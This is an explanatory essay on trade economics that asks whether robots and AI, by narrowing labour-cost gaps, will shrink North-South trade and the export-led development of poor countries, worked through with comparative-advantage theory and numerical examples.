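# Robots, AI and the labour-cost case for international trade

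## How differences in labour cost give rise to trade

Countries gain from international trade when buying something abroad costs them less than making it at home. In trade between rich and poor countries, which economists call the North and the South, much of the saving comes from cheaper labour. The *FY2025 Survey on Business Conditions of Japanese Companies Operating Overseas* (2026), run by Japan's trade-promotion agency, JETRO, found that a factory worker in Bangladesh cost a Japanese-affiliated firm an average of $1,736 a year in 2025, including bonuses and social security. The average was $12,667 in China and $63,781 in Australia. The Australian average comes from only ten firms and the Bangladeshi average from fifteen, but the gap between them is too large for any plausible error to close.

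Robots and artificial intelligence (AI) can do some of the work people do, and a robot costs roughly the same in any country. Some therefore argue that, as machines take over more tasks, rich countries will have less reason to buy from poor ones. Bargaining power would then shift from workers and their countries to the owners of machines, computing power, energy and land. Critics reply that trade never depended on cheap labour alone. Assessing these arguments requires some trade theory, part of which is two centuries old.

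### Comparative advantage

Suppose the North needs 2 hours of labour to make a shirt and 4 to make a machine, while the South needs 4 and 20. The North has an absolute advantage in both goods, since it needs fewer hours for each. It can still gain from trade, because a machine takes as much labour as two shirts in the North and five in the South.

But workers can't spend the same hour making both shirts and machines, so a shirt has an opportunity cost, which is the machine output a country gives up to make it. The North could make half a machine in the 2 hours it needs for a shirt, while the South could make only a fifth of a machine in the 4 hours it needs. The South gives up less for each shirt, so it has a comparative advantage in shirts. The North has a comparative advantage in machines, because it gives up two shirts to make a machine, while the South would give up five.

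Wages turn these ratios into prices. Take a wage of $20 an hour in the North and $5 in the South:

| | Hours, North | Hours, South | Cost, North | Cost, South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 2 | 4 | $40 | $20 |
| Machine | 4 | 20 | $80 | $100 |

Buyers everywhere get their shirts from the South and their machines from the North. The Northern wage here is four times the Southern wage, and it must stay between two and five times the Southern wage because the North is twice as productive in shirts and five times as productive in machines. If the Northern wage were less than double the Southern wage, the North would undersell the South in both goods, nobody would buy Southern products, and Southern wages would fall until the South could sell shirts again. If it were more than five times the Southern wage, nobody would buy Northern products. Ossa (2025), in *Ricardian Trade Theory*, derives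 the general rule that the wage ratio must lie between the two productivity ratios, here 4/2 and 20/4.

Both sides gain from trade. A Northern worker can buy a Southern shirt with one hour's wages instead of spending two hours making one, and a Southern worker can buy a Northern machine with 16 hours' wages instead of spending 20 hours making one. Demand for the two goods determines where in the range the wage ratio settles, and therefore how the gain is divided. The whole gain would go to the North at a ratio of 5 and to the South at a ratio of 2.

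The idea goes back to David Ricardo's chapter *On Foreign Trade* (1817). In his example, England needs the labour of 100 men for a year to make some cloth and 120 to make some wine, while Portugal needs 90 for the same cloth and 80 for the same wine. Portugal needs less labour for both, but it still gains by making wine and buying English cloth.

### Why low wages do not make a country cheap

In the example, Southern workers earn a quarter of the Northern wage, yet a Southern machine costs more because buyers pay for unit labour cost, the labour cost of one unit of output. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines this in its *Unit labour costs* indicator as labour compensation per hour divided by output per hour.

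Real figures show how far this can depart from wages. Golub, Ceglowski and colleagues (2017), in *Can Africa compete with China in manufacturing?*, compared factory workers in several countries with those in the United States in 2010. A selection, with the United States set at 1 (the entries are rounded, so they do not divide exactly):

| | Productivity | Wage | Unit labour cost |
|---|---|---|---|
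| India | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| China | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| Bangladesh | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| Mexico | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Malawi | 0.03 | 0.05 | 1.79 |
| Brazil | 0.13 | 0.25 | 1.92 |

*Unit labour costs, productivity and international competitiveness* reports that wages and productivity tend to move together, so countries differ less in unit labour cost, the cost of the labour in a unit of output, than in pay. Malawian workers earned a twentieth of the American wage, but their unit labour cost was 79% higher than in the United States. In Bangladesh, where wages were 2% of the American level, unit labour cost was only 30% lower.

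The "pauper-labour argument" holds that cheap foreign workers will undercut a rich country across the board. The textbook answer is that low wages reflect low productivity, which is why Caves, Frankel and Jones, in *Technology and International Income Distribution*, call the argument invalid. But they record a large departure from this pattern in China, where productivity in 2002 was about 9% of the American level and the wage only 3%, which puts unit labour cost at around a third of the American level. They attribute this mainly to an undervalued currency. The gap in unit labour cost, which is what matters for trade, is therefore real but much smaller than the wage gap, and it changes with exchange rates as well as pay.

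Unit labour cost also leaves out the quality of infrastructure. Ethiopia and Tanzania had unit labour costs at or below China's in 2010, but Golub and colleagues point to frequent power cuts, poor roads and slow ports in both African countries. They still focus on labour, for a reason that bears directly on robots: capital, parts and energy can cross borders, so their prices tend to even out between countries, whereas most workers stay where they are.

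### Abundant labour and abundant capital

Ricardo took differences in productivity as given. Two Swedish economists, Eli Heckscher and Bertil Ohlin, explained how trade could arise even if every country had access to the same techniques. Countries have labour, capital and land in different proportions. Where workers are plentiful and capital is scarce, wages are low relative to the cost of capital, and goods that take a lot of labour are cheap. A country therefore tends to export goods that require a lot of whichever factor it has in abundance.

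In an example from Caves, Frankel and Jones's *Factor Endowments and Trade II*, a unit of clothing takes 3 units of labour and 1 of capital, and a unit of food takes 1 of labour and 2 of capital. A country with 200 units of each factor can employ them all only by making 40 units of clothing and 80 of food. A second country with 300 units of labour and the same capital must make 80 units of clothing and 60 of food to employ everything. With 50% more labour, the second country makes twice as much clothing and less food, so it will export clothing unless tastes in the two countries differ greatly.

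The model also shows who gains inside each country, which Ricardo's example cannot do because labour is its only input. Suppose food costs $10 everywhere and, before trade, clothing sells for $8 in the labour-rich country and $12 in the other. At those prices, a unit of labour earns $1.20 in the labour-rich country and $2.80 in the other, while a unit of capital earns $4.40 and $3.60 respectively. Trade brings the price of clothing to $10, the wage to $2 and the return on capital to $4 in both countries. Workers therefore gain in the labour-rich country and lose in the other, and the reverse is true for owners of capital.

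Full equalisation of this kind requires countries to have the same technology and factor proportions that are not too different. Actual trade fits the theory in some cases but not others. Golub and colleagues note that many African countries have few natural resources and many underemployed workers, yet import their labour-intensive goods from China.

### How factories and offices moved abroad

Ricardo's result depended on capital staying in its home country. If capital moved freely, he wrote, English capitalists would do better to make both the cloth and the wine in Portugal. He expected most of them not to move their capital, because they would fear for their property and be reluctant to live under foreign laws.

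That restraint has weakened a great deal. De Backer and DeStefano, two OECD economists, describe how freer trade and investment and better information and communication technology let firms spread production over long distances in the 1990s and 2000s. Moving a stage of production abroad is called offshoring, and the resulting sequence of stages, often in several countries, is called a value chain. Low-cost suppliers were a major reason to offshore, but firms also wanted to be near growing markets.

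When production can be split into stages, firms can move a single stage to where labour costs less. Suppose a Northern machine takes 4 hours of labour, including one hour of final assembly that costs $20. Southern workers might need 3 hours to assemble it, but at $5 an hour they would cost only $15. If shipping costs less than the $5 saved, the firm would move assembly to the South, even though the South could never compete in whole machines. A firm may also take its own production methods with it. If these let Southern workers sew a shirt in 2 hours, as Northern workers do, the shirt would cost $10 instead of $20.

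Services, including office work, followed goods into these chains. Service pay also differs widely between countries. JETRO puts average monthly base pay for non-manufacturing staff at $4,578 in Australia, $743 in India and $574 in the Philippines.

Host countries may have more at stake than the shirt example implies. Goldberg and Ruta (2026) point out in *The Narrowing Path* that standard trade models predict only modest gains compared with the growth South Korea actually had. They attribute the difference to slower processes: exporters grew large enough to adopt modern technology and learned from foreign customers and partners, and trade agreements held governments to reforms. A country that loses its place in a value chain could lose these benefits as well.

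### When a machine takes over a task

Automation is the transfer of a task from people to machines or software. Economists analyse it task by task because a machine rarely replaces a whole job at once. A firm automates a task when a machine can do it at a lower cost than a worker.

If sewing a collar takes a Northern worker 6 minutes and costs $2, and takes a Southern worker 12 minutes and costs $1, a robot that sews collars for $3 each will replace neither worker. At $1.50 it will replace the Northern worker but not the Southern one, and it will replace both only if it costs less than $1. High-wage countries therefore automate first. The North–South cost gap on this task falls from $1 to 50 cents once the North uses the $1.50 robot, and to zero once both countries use robots.

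Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers (2018), in *Robots, Tasks and Trade*, build this choice into a Ricardian model. They assume that every country can rent robots at the same price. Their formula for the share of tasks that robots perform in an industry comes down to

K × xⁿ / (1 + xⁿ)

where K is the share of tasks that robots are technically able to do, x is the worker's cost for a typical task divided by the robot's, and n governs how sharply firms switch when relative costs change. Cheaper robots or dearer workers raise x and push the share up towards K. It can go no further. The remaining tasks still need people, and for those the wage gap counts as much as before, so how far automation narrows the cost gap on a finished shirt depends heavily on K.

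### Three claims to keep apart

The collar example supports the claim that automation shrinks the labour-cost gap between North and South. Two bigger claims are often made alongside it, but neither follows from a smaller cost gap alone. The first is that trade, or the gains from it, will shrink. The second is that asset owners will gain power, meaning those who own robots, software, computing power, energy, land, minerals or shares in firms, as opposed to those who live by wages.

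Trade might survive even if robots halve the North's hours for both goods in the shirts and machines example, to 1 for a shirt and 2 for a machine (ignoring the cost of the robots). At the old wages, a Northern shirt would then cost $20, the same as a Southern one. But to make a shirt, the North still gives up half a machine and the South a fifth of one. The ratio of Northern to Southern wages must now lie between 4 and 10. Once it rises above 4, Southern shirts are cheaper again, and there is as much to gain from trade as before.

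If the robots help only with shirts, and cut the North's time per shirt from 2 hours to 0.8, a shirt takes a fifth as much labour as a machine in both countries, and neither gains from trading. Ricardo similarly wrote that if England discovered a good enough way of making wine, its trade with Portugal would stop, even though nothing had changed in Portugal. Northerners, who used to work an hour for an imported shirt, now need only 0.8 hours to make their own, but Southerners are back to working 20 hours for a machine. The effect on poor countries therefore depends largely on whether automation saves labour mainly in the goods they export.

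The volume of trade also does not always rise and fall with the cost gap. In the model of Artuc and colleagues, Northern firms that use robots make some things they used to import, but they also produce more and so need more parts, some of which come from the South. In theory, either effect could be larger.

The claim about power needs further premises. That model assumes that anyone can rent a robot at the going price and that many firms compete. Under those conditions, robot owners collect a rental but cannot dictate terms, and much of the saving reaches buyers. Ricardo similarly thought that machinery in general lowered prices, but raised the rate of profit only if it lowered the prices of the things workers live on. Owners gain bargaining power when they control something scarce that others cannot do without. They can then charge a rent, which is income above what would keep the asset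 in use, because the other side's outside option (what it gets if no deal is made) is poor.

A fall in trade might even hurt some owners. In the clothing-and-food example, ending trade raises wages in the capital-rich country from $2 to $2.80 and lowers the return on capital from $4 to $3.60. If Northern owners gain, it will be because machines have replaced workers or because the owners hold a scarce input, and that could happen while trade is growing. For instance, Southern factories might keep exporting shirts made with robots and software rented from a handful of foreign firms.

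## The view that robots remove the reason to produce where wages are low

Factories in poor countries could also lose those export orders altogether. If machines do nearly all the work on a shirt, a firm saves little by making it where wages are low, and may as well make it near its buyers. Poor countries would then lose the kind of industry with which South Korea and Taiwan began to escape poverty.

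The columnist Matthew Yglesias makes this case in *We may miss the sweatshops* (The Argument, 2026). Almost every country that has industrialised since Britain started with textiles, he writes, because making clothes takes a lot of labour and fairly simple machines. Recent industrialisers could sell to rich countries because their cheap labour was valuable to customers there. But nobody buys socks because they feel connected to whoever made them, he argues, so once a robot can make socks for less, "that's where the entire market will go".

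### Forecasts and scenarios

Yglesias describes what would follow if robots could make everything. He accepts that full automation is far from certain, and defends the exercise as scenario planning. Proenca (2026), in *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, also assumes the technology arrives, with "transformative" meaning that AI changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He says he is not predicting this, and he calls his picture of poor countries' prospects close to the worst case.

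Other sources do forecast job losses. According to Oxfam's *What does Artificial Intelligence mean for the future of poor countries?*, the five million women who work in Bangladesh's garment industry "will probably be replaced by robots" closer to the consumer. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (2025) cites experts who think Bangladesh could lose as much as 60% of its garment jobs in 15 years. In Axios' *Robots could hobble developing countries* (2017), which predates the current generation of AI, the economist Daron Acemoglu named Vietnam, China and Indonesia among the potential losers from robots.

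Dani Rodrik, an economist at Harvard, makes a claim mainly about the present. In a 2018 paper, *New Technologies, Global Value Chains, and Developing Economies*, he argued that new technologies favour skilled over unskilled labour. This weakens poor countries' comparative advantage in labour-intensive manufacturing and reduces their gains from trade, much as in the shirts and machines example when robots helped only with shirts. He added that value chains make it harder for a poor country to use extra unskilled workers in place of other inputs. For instance, if a foreign buyer requires precision that only a certain machine can achieve, the factory needs that machine however little its workers earn.

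Rodrik (2026), in *How I Became a Manufacturing Skeptic*, argues that manufacturing used to employ large numbers of low-skilled workers without requiring much of a country's government or infrastructure, but now needs skills and technology that poor countries lack because they are poor. He still thinks industrialisation is desirable, but "less feasible". He predicts that African countries that copy East Asia will get, at best, a few productive exporters while most of their workers stay in low-productivity jobs.

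Zongyuan Zoe Liu's report for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The End of Convergence* (2026), also offers a diagnosis, but robots are at most part of it. One chapter covers the falling returns to cheap labour, and others cover geopolitics and the green transition. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan industrialised with protection, aid and market access that the United States gave them for Cold War reasons. Today's poor countries instead face security restrictions, climate regulations and rich countries' subsidies, and Liu concludes that the development ladder "is becoming harder to climb". If she is right, poor countries could lose the chance to develop through exports even if robots never become able to sew clothes, so a fall in their exports would not be enough to show that robots were the cause.

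### How much work the robots must do

AI Frontiers compares a garment worker on $3 a day with an American on $150. That gap easily covers the cost of shipping, but it saves money only on work that people still do. As machines take over more of the work, the saving shrinks, while the costs of freight, tariffs and weeks at sea stay the same. Once those costs exceed the saving, a firm does better to produce near its customers. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) says that firms have less incentive to offshore if automation at home can match what they would save on labour abroad.

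A hypothetical example shows how far automation would have to go. Suppose a garment takes an hour of work, which costs $25 in the North and $2 in the South, and freight and tariffs add $4 to a garment shipped from South to North. All other costs are the same in both places and are left out. Northern buyers then pay $6 for a Southern garment and $25 for a Northern one.

Now suppose a robot can do an hour's worth of this work for $5. Southern factories have no use for it, because their workers cost $2, so only the North automates:

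| Share of work automated in the North | Cost of robots | Cost of workers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $25.00 | $25.00 |
| 50% | $2.50 | $12.50 | $15.00 |
| 80% | $4.00 | $5.00 | $9.00 |
| 90% | $4.50 | $2.50 | $7.00 |
| 95% | $4.75 | $1.25 | $6.00 |
| 100% | $5.00 | $0 | $5.00 |

The North must automate 95% of the work to match the South's $6. At 90%, the remaining six minutes of human work cost $2.50, more than a full hour costs in the South.

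Where firms make the garment therefore depends on the last few human tasks. Automating the first 80% of the work saves a Northern factory $16 per garment but still leaves it uncompetitive. Automating the next 15% saves only $3 more, but that is enough to match the South's cost. If one awkward step, such as guiding limp cloth under a needle, takes four minutes and needs a person, the Northern garment costs $6.33 and production stays in the South. With robots at $5 an hour, the North can't match the South in this example unless K, the technical limit on automation in Artuc and colleagues' formula, is at least 95%. If robots cost more than $6 an hour, the North couldn't match the South even with full automation.

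Suppose instead that robots cost $1 an hour. They are now cheaper than Southern workers too, so both sides use them. If both automate the same share of the work, *a*, the costs are:

North: 25(1 − a) + 1a

South: 2(1 − a) + 1a + 4

The robots cost the same in both places, so they do not affect the cost difference. The North's cost disadvantage disappears when the wage gap on the remaining human work, 23(1 − *a*), falls to the $4 of freight and tariff. That happens when *a* is about 83%, and each garment then costs about $5.17.

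These thresholds depend on the other assumptions. If freight and tariff came to $8, the North would need to automate only 75% of the work with $5 robots, or 65% if both sides used $1 robots. A higher tariff therefore reduces the automation needed to move production, and the trade restrictions that worry Liu would make that move happen sooner. Lower Southern productivity also reduces the threshold. If Southern workers needed three hours to do what Northern workers do in one, the threshold with $5 robots and $4 of freight and tariff would again be 75%. For manufacturing as a whole, Golub and colleagues found much wider productivity gaps between the United States and poor countries, though export factories that use foreign methods are probably closer to the Northern level.

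Garments also differ in how hard they are to sew, what they cost to ship and how quickly shops need them. Yglesias's "entire market" might therefore move at once for one kind of sock, but clothing as a whole would move one type of garment at a time.

### The ceiling on wages

So far the Southern wage has stayed at $2, but Southern workers might accept less to keep their jobs. When the North can make the garment for $5 with robots alone, a Southern factory that pays $4 for freight and tariff has $1 left for the hour of labour, so it can keep the order if its workers accept that wage.

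If a robot inside the Southern factory does an hour's worth of sewing for $1, the factory similarly has no reason to pay a person more than $1 for the same work. Mousa (2026), in *AI could keep poor countries poor*, calls this "a ceiling on their earnings", since people may keep the work, but only at or below the machine's price. Her example comes from office work, where posted hourly rates for translators on the freelance platform Upwork fell by more than 20% after ChatGPT appeared.

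The ceiling on wages falls as machines get cheaper, and foreign competition can push it below the price of the machine. If robots in the North could do all the work on a garment for $1, the garment would cost $1 there. A Southern factory couldn't match that price even with unpaid workers, because freight and tariff would add $4.

Before that point, a country could lose much of its gain from trade without losing any orders. Suppose a garment worker could otherwise earn 80 cents an hour on a farm. At a factory wage of $2, she earns a rent of $1.20 an hour, the difference between factory and farm pay. If the wage falls to $1, her rent falls to 20 cents. The factory ships as many garments as before, but Northern buyers pay $5 for each instead of $6.

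A ceiling on factory wages would also cut short the process that made earlier industrialisers richer. According to Mousa, their factories automated after labour had become scarce and expensive. By then many workers were educated and lived in cities, and growing service industries could employ them. If robots are already cheap when a country starts to industrialise, its factory wages may never rise that far.

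The ceiling applies only to work that a machine can do as well as a person. The worker who guides the limp cloth faces no such limit, and her wage could rise if robots made the rest of the factory more productive. The pessimistic argument therefore holds only if robots can do nearly everything in the factory, or if so many people compete for the remaining jobs that wages stay low.

### What poor countries lose with their exports

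An export industry brings in more than wages. Goldberg and Ruta saw scale and lessons from foreign customers as drivers of South Korea's growth. Proenca points out that exports also earn the dollars to buy foreign equipment.

A country that wants to start a new industry usually has to import machines and materials, often priced in dollars or another strong currency. If it doesn't export, it must borrow that currency or rely on money sent home by workers abroad. Mousa cites Sri Lanka's 2022 default as an example of what can happen when a country borrows without exporting.

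Her best evidence that exporters learn from their customers is an experiment in which researchers randomly allocated foreign orders among small rug workshops in Egypt. The workshops that sold abroad reported profits 16–26% higher, and eventually made measurably better rugs with the same looms and materials. Random allocation makes it unlikely that better workshops had simply attracted more foreign customers. But the experiment can't show how much of a whole country's growth comes from such learning.

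Skills can also spread beyond the exporting firms. AI Frontiers describes electronics workers who learn precision manufacturing and supervisors who learn quality control, and who later join competitors or start their own businesses. A highly automated factory has fewer such people to spread skills. Profits from each stage of industrialisation also used to help pay for the next.

According to Rethink Priorities, manufacturing is especially useful to poorly governed countries because factories in poor countries have tended to catch up with the productivity of those in rich ones, whatever the quality of local institutions. Most services and farming have not caught up in this way. Even in manufacturing, though, catch-up between 1990 and 2018 was concentrated in small groups of formal firms.

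Supporters of this view disagree about how much growth depends on exports. Mousa writes that every country with sustained rapid growth since 1950 achieved it through exports, and Acemoglu told Axios much the same in 2017. Rodrik instead credits services with the rapid growth of developing economies over the last three decades. He cites research by Tianyu Fan, Michael Peters and Fabrizio Zilibotti that traces India's growth to rising productivity in local consumer services such as shops and hospitality, rather than to its exports of software and office work. If that is right, India is a large exception to the pattern Mousa describes.

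Rodrik also estimates that 1.5 billion of the developing world's two billion workers have jobs that require no university education and face no international competition. Robots in Northern factories would not directly displace these workers, but would make them less likely to get better jobs in export factories.

### Could the South use robots too?

One objection is that a Southern factory could combine cheap workers with cheap robots and undercut a Northern factory with the same robots but expensive workers. A reader who commented on Yglesias's essay went further, suggesting that poor communities could pool their money to buy a few robots and use the income to buy more, so that growth might start slowly but would be exponential.

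In the garment example, if only the North used $1 robots, it would have to automate 79% of the work to match the South. If the South used them too, the threshold would rise only to 83%. Low wages are an advantage only in the tasks that people still do. Once robots do everything, a garment costs Northern buyers $1 from a local factory and $5 from a Southern one.

Proenca also expects AI to create such profitable investments in rich countries that capital flows there and interest rates rise. Poor countries would then pay more to borrow and attract fewer foreign investors, who often bring know-how with them. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Widen the Gap Between Rich and Poor Nations* (Alonso, Kothari and Rehman, 2020) reaches a similar result in a model of one advanced and one developing country, where firms produce with labour, capital and robots. In the model, new technology draws investment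 towards the advanced country, where automation is already established.

Newcomers may also need more money to start. AI Frontiers notes that a country could once begin making textiles with little capital, because low wages made up for its inferior equipment. Competitive garment factories are now beginning to need AI-powered cutting systems, and electronics factories rely increasingly on automated assembly and optical inspection. Existing exporters may be able to pay for this equipment while new ones cannot. Poor countries must also buy much of it with dollars, and they would earn fewer dollars as their exports fell.

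Acemoglu (2020) offers a different reason to doubt that the technology will suit poor countries. A few companies in the United States and China direct AI research, he argues, and they focus on automating tasks rather than on tools that would make workers more productive. Most developing countries' comparative advantage is still cheap labour, so they have more to gain from such tools.

The arguments about financing are weaker than the arithmetic as an explanation of why exports would leave. A robot that undercuts a $2 worker is cheap by definition, and a foreign firm could bring its own robots and financing. Even if expensive credit doubled the cost of a robot hour in the South from $1 to $2, the threshold in the garment example would only fall from 83% back to 79%. Expensive credit matters more for whether poor countries can build industries that serve their own people.

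Those industries would have some protection, because freight and tariffs also raise the price of Northern goods sold in the South. If robots let the North make the garment for $5 and sending it south cost another $4, it would sell there for $9, while a Southern factory could make it for $2. Yglesias concedes that cheap AI might help poor countries develop industries for their own consumers by reducing their need for imported expertise and expensive infrastructure, though he is not optimistic. Proenca wants governments to help local firms acquire AI-enhanced machines, so that investment raises incomes and higher incomes pay for more investment. But people who earn $2 an hour can't buy many garments, and selling to them doesn't bring in the dollars needed to buy more machines.

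## The view that comparative advantage survives automation

Even a country whose robots can make any good has limited machines, energy and land, so using them to make clothes leaves less for making other goods. Comparative advantage depends on what a country gives up to make a good, so trade economists expect it to outlast cheap labour.

*Should We Tax Trade?* (Costinot and Werning, 2026) describes trade as a technology. A country can get electric cars by building them or by making something else and exchanging it for cars, and it gains from trading whenever that uses fewer of its resources. Robots improve domestic production as a way of getting goods when they help to make what the country imports, and they improve trade when they help to make its exports.

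### Trade without wages

Imagine two countries where machines do all the work and energy is the only scarce input:

| | Energy per tonne of metal | Energy per batch of clothes | What a tonne of metal costs in clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 2 units | 2 units | 1 batch |
| Country B | 8 units | 4 units | 2 batches |

A needs less energy than B to make either good. To make a tonne of metal, A gives up one batch of clothes while B gives up two, so A exports metal and B exports clothes, at a price between one and two batches per tonne. At 1.5 batches, A can use 2 units of energy to make a tonne of metal and exchange it for 1.5 batches of clothes, when the same energy would have made only one batch at home. B uses 6 units to make those 1.5 batches and gets a tonne of metal that it would have needed 8 units to make.

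The price of energy has the same role here as wages had in the shirts and machines example. At 1.5 batches per tonne, energy costs three times as much in A as in B, so B can sell clothes even though its machines use twice as much energy to make them.

All this assumes that B's energy stays in B. If B could send it to A for nothing, it would do better to export the energy, since A's machines get more out of every unit. The two countries would still trade, but B would have no clothing industry. Oil is cheap to transport, electricity costs more, and land and sunshine can't be moved.

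A and B have different machines, but countries with identical machines can also trade, as long as goods need more than one input. In Caves, Frankel and Jones's clothing-and-food example, both countries used the same techniques and traded because one had more labour. The numbers would be the same if energy replaced labour in the example.

### When the cost ratios become equal

Now suppose B improves its metalworks, so that a tonne of metal takes 4 units of energy instead of 8. B still needs more energy than A, twice as much for each good, but making a tonne of metal now means giving up one batch of clothes in both countries. They no longer have this reason to trade, just as in the shirts and machines example when robots helped only with shirts.

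Only A is worse off. It used to get 1.5 batches of clothes for 2 units of energy and now gets one, while B used to need 6 units for a tonne of imported metal and now makes it with 4. Samuelson (2004) made this point about China and the United States in *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists*. He argued that if China gets better at making what America used to export, American income per head can fall permanently, even though income per head rises for the world as a whole.

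Later work suggests that danger is smaller. *Can Productivity Progress in China hurt the US?* extends Samuelson's example to three goods and concludes that if China keeps improving, both countries are likely to benefit in the end. Di Giovanni, Levchenko and Zhang (2014), in *The Global Welfare Impact of China*, simulated a China that catches up fastest in the industries where it has a comparative disadvantage. Their results contradicted Samuelson's conjecture for the large majority of countries.

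Robots could bring cost ratios closer together if they worked equally well everywhere and replaced the skills in which countries now differ. The ratios are very unlikely to become equal across thousands of goods, but they can converge partway, and they already have. Levchenko and Zhang, in *The Evolution of Comparative Advantage*, estimate what would have happened if each country had kept its 1960s comparative advantage while its average productivity grew as fast as it actually did. Countries would have traded more, and the median country would have been 1.6% better off. Outside the OECD, the effect ranges from 4.6% worse off to 41.9% better off, so convergence has left some countries much worse off than they would otherwise have been.

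### Gains from scale and variety

Countries can gain from trade even if their costs are identical. The economist Paul Krugman showed how in a 1979 model, which he developed further in Krugman (1980). The gains arise because firms pay some costs only once per product, however much they sell, and because buyers like variety.

Suppose two identical countries each have 1,000 hours of machine time. Programming the machines for a new style of shirt takes 100 hours, and making each shirt then takes one hour. Without trade, each country might make 100 shirts in each of five styles. If they trade, each can drop a style and make 150 shirts in each of the other four, which also takes 1,000 hours. As long as the countries make different styles and export half their output, buyers in each can choose from eight styles instead of five and get 600 shirts instead of 500.

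Automation may well increase these gains. If robots need more programming but less time per shirt, fixed costs make up a larger share of total costs, and a firm saves more by spreading them over customers in many countries.

Trade of this kind is common. In his Nobel lecture, *The Increasing Returns Revolution in Trade and Geography*, Krugman (2008) compares British trade before the First World War with British trade in the 1990s. Before the war, Britain exported manufactured goods and imported raw materials, often from distant countries. By the 1990s, both its exports and its imports were mainly manufactured goods, and much of this trade was with the rest of Europe. I think this is the strongest historical evidence that trade can thrive without a large labour-cost gap.

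This argument is less reassuring for poor countries. In a simplified model from the same lecture, a firm sells in two markets and chooses between one factory and two. It builds only one if a second would cost more than it saved in freight. For instance, if a second factory cost $10 million a year and saved $4 of freight on each of 2 million garments, the firm would save only $8 million, so it wouldn't build the factory. Other things equal, the single factory goes to the larger market. Low wages can outweigh market size, but robots would make wages matter less. Economies of scale could then keep world trade high while factories moved to rich countries.

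### When one country is much less productive

Krugman's 1979 result was for two equal countries. In *When Autarky Trumps Free and Costless Trade* (2025, accepted by *Theoretical Economics*), Morgan, Tumlinson and Várdy keep his model but let the countries differ. They prove that if one country's productivity is low enough, the other would be better off in autarky, with no trade at all, even when there are no tariffs or freight costs. In their main example, where the countries are otherwise identical, this happens when the less productive country is less than a fifth as productive as the other.

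The proof assumes that every product has a choke price, above which a household buys none of it. Suppose a household would pay up to $10 for the first shirt in any style, and $1 less for each further one. If a domestic style costs $6, the household buys about four shirts. It spends $24 and would have paid about $8 more, so its surplus is 33 cents per dollar spent. If a foreign style costs $9.50, the average household buys only half a shirt a year, and its surplus is less than 3 cents per dollar.

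Trade replaces some of the first kind of spending with the second. Domestic firms grow because they now export, but the country's labour is limited, so it can support fewer firms and fewer domestic styles. Households lose whole styles that they valued and gain foreign ones that are barely worth the price. No household has a reason to refuse the imports, because its own purchases don't affect which domestic styles survive.

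The less productive country, by contrast, loses if trade stops. When its productivity is very low, its own products are so expensive that its people buy only imports.

Golub and colleagues found productivity gaps of this size between Indian and American factories, and the gaps would widen if only the North used robots. But the theorem is a weak reason to expect the North to lose from trade with the South. Krugman's model leaves out comparative advantage, which is the main reason the two trade. The loss also shrinks to nothing as the partner's productivity approaches zero, because trade shrinks to nothing as well. And the result reverses under the assumption about tastes that most trade models use, in which there is no choke price, so households always buy at least a little of everything.

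### How large the gains are

Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, found that many trade models, including Krugman's from 1980, give the same formula for a country's gains from trade. As a share of its income, the gains are

1 − λ^(1/ε)

where λ is the share of spending that goes to domestic goods. The trade elasticity, ε, is roughly the percentage by which imports fall relative to domestic sales when trade costs rise by 1%. A low elasticity means that buyers find imports hard to replace, so the gains are larger:

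| Domestic share of spending | Elasticity of 2 | Elasticity of 4 | Elasticity of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 10.6% | 5.4% | 2.8% |
| 0.90 | 5.1% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| 0.95 | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |

Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2013), in *Trade Theory with Numbers*, applied the formula to 2008 data with an elasticity of 5. The estimated gains from trade were 1.5% of income in Brazil, 1.8% in the United States and 8.1% in Hungary. They advise taking these figures with "more than a grain of salt", and find that the gains tend to be much larger in models with several industries and trade in parts.

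If robots led a Northern country to raise its domestic share of spending from 0.8 to 0.9, its gains from trade would fall from 5.4% to 2.6% of income, assuming a trade elasticity of 4. The country could still be richer. If robots also raised its income from 100 to 120, the income it would have without trade would rise from 94.6 to 116.9. Its gains from trade would shrink because it could produce more on its own.

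A Southern country that lost its export orders could afford fewer imports. If its domestic share also rose from 0.8 to 0.9, a version of the same formula implies that its real income would fall by 2.9%. Unless it used robots too, it would have no rise in productivity to make up for this.

The formula can't predict how far the domestic share will move, and it rests on strong assumptions:

- Buyers substitute between products at a constant rate.
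- Labour is the only input.
- Each extra unit costs the same to make.
- Firms either compete perfectly or each sell their own variety in a crowded market.
- The value of a country's exports equals that of its imports.
- Profits are a constant share of sales.
- A given rise in trade costs has the same proportional effect on imports from any country, relative to domestic sales.

The formula assumes that labour is the only input and that the profit share is fixed, so robot owners can't gain at workers' expense. It therefore can't be used to judge whether power shifts to them. It also leaves out the slower benefits that Goldberg and Ruta think explain much of South Korea's growth.

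### What smaller gains would mean for tariffs

If robots reduce the gains from trade, tariffs become less costly. In the garment example from the pessimists' case, a Southern garment cost Northern buyers $6, including $4 for freight and tariffs. I'll treat that $4 as freight alone. Before automation, a Northern garment cost $25, so a tariff high enough to keep Southern garments out would have cost the North an extra $19 for every garment it made instead of importing. With 90% of the work automated, a Northern garment costs $7 and the extra cost is only $1. The tariff also deprives some people of clothes they would have bought at $6 but won't buy at $7.

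But giving up even small gains from trade is a loss. Costinot and Werning derive a general rule that a tariff should equal the part of the harm from one more unit of imports that the buyer doesn't take into account. The total gains from trade don't appear in the rule, so a fall in those gains is no reason to raise the tariff.

National security can be a reason for a tariff, because a firm that buys from a hostile country has little incentive to consider how its purchases strengthen that country. Buyers may also ignore the risk that their own country would run short in a crisis. If the ignored risk were worth 50 cents per imported garment, a 50-cent tariff would be justified. It wouldn't bring production home while Northern garments cost $1 more than Southern ones, but it would if better robots cut the difference to 30 cents. The risk would be the same, but automation would have made it less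 expensive to avoid. Even then, a stockpile or a second foreign supplier might cost less than a tariff.

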